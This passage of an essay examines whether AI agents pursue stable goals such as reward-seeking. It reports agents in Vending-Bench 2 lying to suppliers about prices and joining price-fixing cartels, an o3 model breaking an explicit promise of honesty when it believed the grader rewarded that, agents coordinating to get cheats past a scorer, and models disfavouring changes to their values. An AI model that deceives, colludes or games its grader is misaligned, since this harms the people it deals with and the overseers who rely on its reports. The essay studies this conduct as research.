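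Mazeika and colleagues emphasize that a hyperbolic curve gives the distant future considerable weight. People also discount hyperbolically, so larger models may have become more like the people whose writing they learned from. Every choice in the experiment included money available immediately, and the main analysis excluded models whose choices gave no consistent curve, so preference reversal remains a prediction.

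Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity would predict. But rating a future poorly takes no effort, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models resist having their values changed. They also changed one model's preferences by training it to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions.

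### Lying for a lower price

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 have more at stake than a model answering a questionnaire, and some deceive their suppliers to make more money. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced prices for months. It had used that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the price. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower a price from $2.55 to $2.45. Two steps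 later, on day 303, it told another wholesaler that the first was already charging $2.45.

These agents knew the true prices, worked out which false figure would help, and gave it to someone who could not check it. In two of the three cases, they did so more than halfway through a simulated year. This is much better evidence of pursuing a goal than a high balance, because it shows the agent choosing means to an end. The behavior is also much more coherent than in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that ended with a report to the FBI.

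But lying for a discount could be obedience, reward-seeking or a desire for money, because the prompt asks for the largest possible balance and names no other criterion. To help distinguish these, the owner could add a line saying that a lie to a supplier will disqualify the run. An obedient agent would stop lying, and so would a reward-seeker that expected to be caught. An agent that wanted money for itself would have a reason to keep lying wherever it thought nobody would notice.

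An agent's scaffold can make a bad habit last. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this from the supplier. It could then read this policy in its notes and follow it even after the original decision had left the context window. An owner might well end the practice by correcting the notes, which would be harder if the habit came from the model's training.

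### Cartels and successive versions

When agents ran competing machines in the arena version of the test, Claude Opus 5 took up price-fixing in every game, whereas Opus 5.5 rejected the idea about thirty times. An agent that colluded one time in ten would refuse thirty independent chances in a row only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). These chances were not independent, since they came from four games and an agent can reread its earlier reasoning. Even so, the two versions seem to have had settled and opposite attitudes to cartels.

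OpenAI's models differ in a similar way. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen do so. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

These models did not become more alike in their methods as they got better at making money. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, while Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and continued to lie. A simple version of instrumental convergence would predict more similarity, since the same methods work for all agents. Bostrom's more careful thesis is only that capable agents will tend to seek things like resources. Every one of these agents did try to accumulate money, but they were instructed to, so the result is weak evidence about what they would seek without those instructions.

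Differences in training are the likeliest explanation for the differences in conduct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how reinforcement learning changes a behaviour in each batch of training:

change = constant × prevalence × advantage.

Prevalence is how often the model already shows the behaviour, and advantage is how much better than average it scores when it does. Suppose a model proposes a cartel in 2 percent of its practice games, with an advantage of 0.5, and haggles honestly in 40 percent, with an advantage of 0.05. Multiplying prevalence by advantage gives 0.01 for cartels and 0.02 for honest haggling, so honest haggling grows twice as fast even though cartels have ten times the advantage. A developer could make cartels rarer by penalizing them, which would make their advantage negative. A related equation, with its constant fitted on one run, predicted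 the improvement in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The report used such predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. It is not known whether the formula works for something like price-fixing, but it shows how two equally capable versions of a model could end up with opposite habits.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the stated preferences of different models become more similar as the models get larger, and suspect overlapping training text is the cause. This finding is compatible with the arena results if the text gives models similar opinions and later training on tasks gives them different ways of working. If so, models' similar answers to questions don't show that they will behave alike when they run a business.

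### Whose approval a model seeks

Opus 5.5 might refuse to join cartels because it objects to them, or because it expects whoever reads its transcripts to object. Alexander Meinke, one of the researchers behind the reward-seeking study, separates these possibilities in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). A model hacks its reward if it does something its developers did not intend and scores well for it. It seeks reward if it works out what would score well and acts on that. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, behaves exactly as its developers wanted while still seeking reward.

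Asking a model about its motives is not enough to identify them. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognized such a question as a test and reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. They therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented documents. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks for double quotation marks in code. The documents never described a model acting on the grader's preference, so the trained model could not simply copy that behavior from them.

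In early trials, the researchers changed only one belief, and the results misled them. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law. The researchers then put two authorities in conflict. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style and users another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the code follows the grader's preference in both cases, a wish to please users can't explain it. To check the method, they trained separate models to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

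They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

In the most worrying experiment, a model could complete a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. One of two copies of the model learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

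| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 late in training. The model followed the grader's preference in both conditions. A model whose main goal was honesty would have kept its promise in both, and one loyal to the leadership would have broken it more often in the second.

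OpenAI does not offer these snapshots to customers, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claim about reward-seeking to the kinds of task they tested. The finding also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's, so both results can be right. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces reward-seeking, but researchers do not yet know how much or what kind of reinforcement learning is needed.

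### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The essay *Physics of RL* suggests that whether agents that stay on task pursue stable goals depends partly on how varied the tasks are. It compares tricks that work on one task with a habit of asking what the grader wants, which could help on every task.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A round of training on a task strengthens that task's own trick by 1 unit and the habit by 0.3 units. The trick is useless elsewhere, but the habit carries over, so on each task it also gains 0.1 units from every other task. With N tasks, the habit gains

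0.3 + 0.1 × (N − 1)

units per round. It gains less than the tricks if there are fewer than eight tasks, the same amount if there are eight, and about five times as much if there are 50. Spreading a fixed amount of training over more tasks slows the habit and the tricks equally, so the crossover stays at eight.

In the essay's fuller model, training on a wide enough variety of situations makes thinking about the grader dominant, even in an AI that hardly ever did so at first. If this is right, widening the range of training situations is a poor way to prevent reward-seeking. But the essay calls some of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic, and readers found others. One pointed out that working out what a grader rewards may be of little use without the skill to produce it, in which case training might as well develop the skill directly. The same reader observed that arithmetic also carries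 over from task to task without being a form of reward-seeking.

The second objection applies more broadly because following instructions and checking whether a delivery has really arrived are also habits that carry over. Varied training should strengthen these habits along with any interest in the grader. Reward-seeking has an advantage over them only where the grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask for. In *Fitness-Seekers*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

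Researchers are starting to replace such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods.

### One goal or many habits

The strongest case for the premise starts from the promise-breaking experiment, in which the model nearly always broke its promise in one condition and nearly always kept it in the other. A single stable aim, to please the grader, explains both results, even though the behaviour might look erratic to someone who saw only the transcripts. Other conduct that seems incoherent might have the same explanation. On this reading, training is producing what Omohundro and Bostrom expected, an agent that treats honesty and whatever task it has been given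 as means to something else. The aim grew stronger as training continued, and companies are doing more of that training every year. Agents can also pursue such an aim together for a long time. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes a METR and Redwood Research investigation that found OpenAI agents coordinating for days to get a scorer to accept cheats.

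One objection to the premise is that "do what the grader rewards" may be less a goal than a rule that models apply in certain contexts. In *Puria's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Puria argues that models follow automatic graders literally but try harder to understand what is wanted when they think a person is judging them. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing models as collections of patterns that particular contexts trigger. Such a model could look single-minded in a programming test, haggle dishonestly in a shop and refuse to join a cartel without having a single ranking of outcomes that explains all three behaviors.

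Reward-seeking must also extend beyond the current run to give an agent the motives in the classical argument. A model that cares only about its mark for the current task resembles the vending agent whose goal ends on day 365. It might cheat, or resist an interruption that would keep it from getting the mark, but it has nothing to protect afterward. A model that wants good marks indefinitely would have a reason to avoid being replaced and perhaps to take control of the grading. The experiments on o3 do not distinguish between these two kinds of model, because both would break the promise.

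On present evidence, the second reading explains more, including the differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, why Olmo doesn't show the effect, and the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose. But a long enough list of context-dependent habits can explain any behaviour, just as Shah's utility functions can. The first reading is easier to disprove, because it predicts that a model which follows its grader in programming will also do so when it runs a shop, answers medical questions or negotiates a contract. The o3 results cover only programming tasks, some of which include an ethical choice.
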